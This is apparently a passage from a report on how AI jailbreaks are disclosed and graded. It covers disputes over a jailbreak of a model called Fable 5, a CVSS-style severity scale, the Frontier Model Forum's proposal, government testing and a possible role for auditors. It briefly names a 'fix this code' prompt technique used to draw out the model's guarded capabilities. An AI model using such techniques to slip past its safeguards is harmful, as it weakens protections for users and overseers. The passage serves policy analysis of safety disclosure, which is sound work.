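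Anthropic's handling of Pliny's claim showed how much the verdict can depend on the developer. The company decided which outputs came from Fable 5, judged whether they were useful to an attacker, and searched its own usage records for harm. It may have been right on every point, but outsiders cannot inspect those records.

Adam Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, describes a similar problem in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*. He writes that developers listen to reports of jailbreaks but dispute their severity, decide alone when to update their safeguards, and don't guarantee that they will act. FAR.AI tests models for many of these companies before release, so he is describing how they treat testers with unusually good access.

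A common scale would at least make disagreements more specific. A tester could accept a developer's score for breadth but challenge the one for capability gain. But the rule that scores can only rise offers less protection than it seems to, because the developer can influence the four scores used to calculate the floor. This is easiest with capability gain, where a zero ends the assessment. The developer also has a reason to prefer low scores, since Anthropic plans to use the scale to decide how quickly it responds, with immediate mitigations for the most severe class of jailbreaks.

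Resilient Cyber expects a scale owned by the companies it evaluates to lack credibility, and would prefer that an independent body maintain it. It favors OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security standards and was already developing a scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The author is a founding member of that project and so has a stake in the recommendation, but the companies do have a conflict of interest.

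The newsletter also argues that a jailbreak score could mislead people as scores from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) have. CVSS, which inspired Anthropic's proposal, rates software flaws from 0 to 10. For years, US federal agencies set repair deadlines largely by these scores, which do not show whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether an attacker can reach the affected system. The government has since replaced that approach with one that considers such circumstances. A jailbreak technique is much more dangerous against an agent that controls a company's servers than against a customer-service chatbot, but none of the four measures records what the jailbroken model can access.

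### Adoption by late 2026

The proposal had moved beyond Anthropic and its partners by November. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading AI developers, proposed a rating system similar to CVSS that grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. An association is better suited to running a shared scale than a single company is, because competitors have reason to object if one of them grades itself too leniently. But they also have a common interest in low grades when the same technique works on all of their models.

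Government testing is a partial outside check. Anthropic promised in June to give officials early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to notify them of significant jailbreaks. The Center for AI Safety cites reporting that the Commerce Department's AI testing centre and the National Security Agency would help set and monitor standards for approving models. If officials can run their own tests, they would not have to choose between a developer's assurances and a rival's report, as they largely had to in June.

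Anthropic's July draft gives no role to outside auditors. An auditor could help most by controlling the comparison behind the capability score, which would involve choosing the tasks, deciding which other tools count, and running the jailbreak on problems those tools cannot solve. For Fable 5, that would have meant trying "fix this code" on flaws that nobody had planted or published. The auditor would also need access to Mythos 5 to see how much of the unguarded model's ability the jailbreak released.
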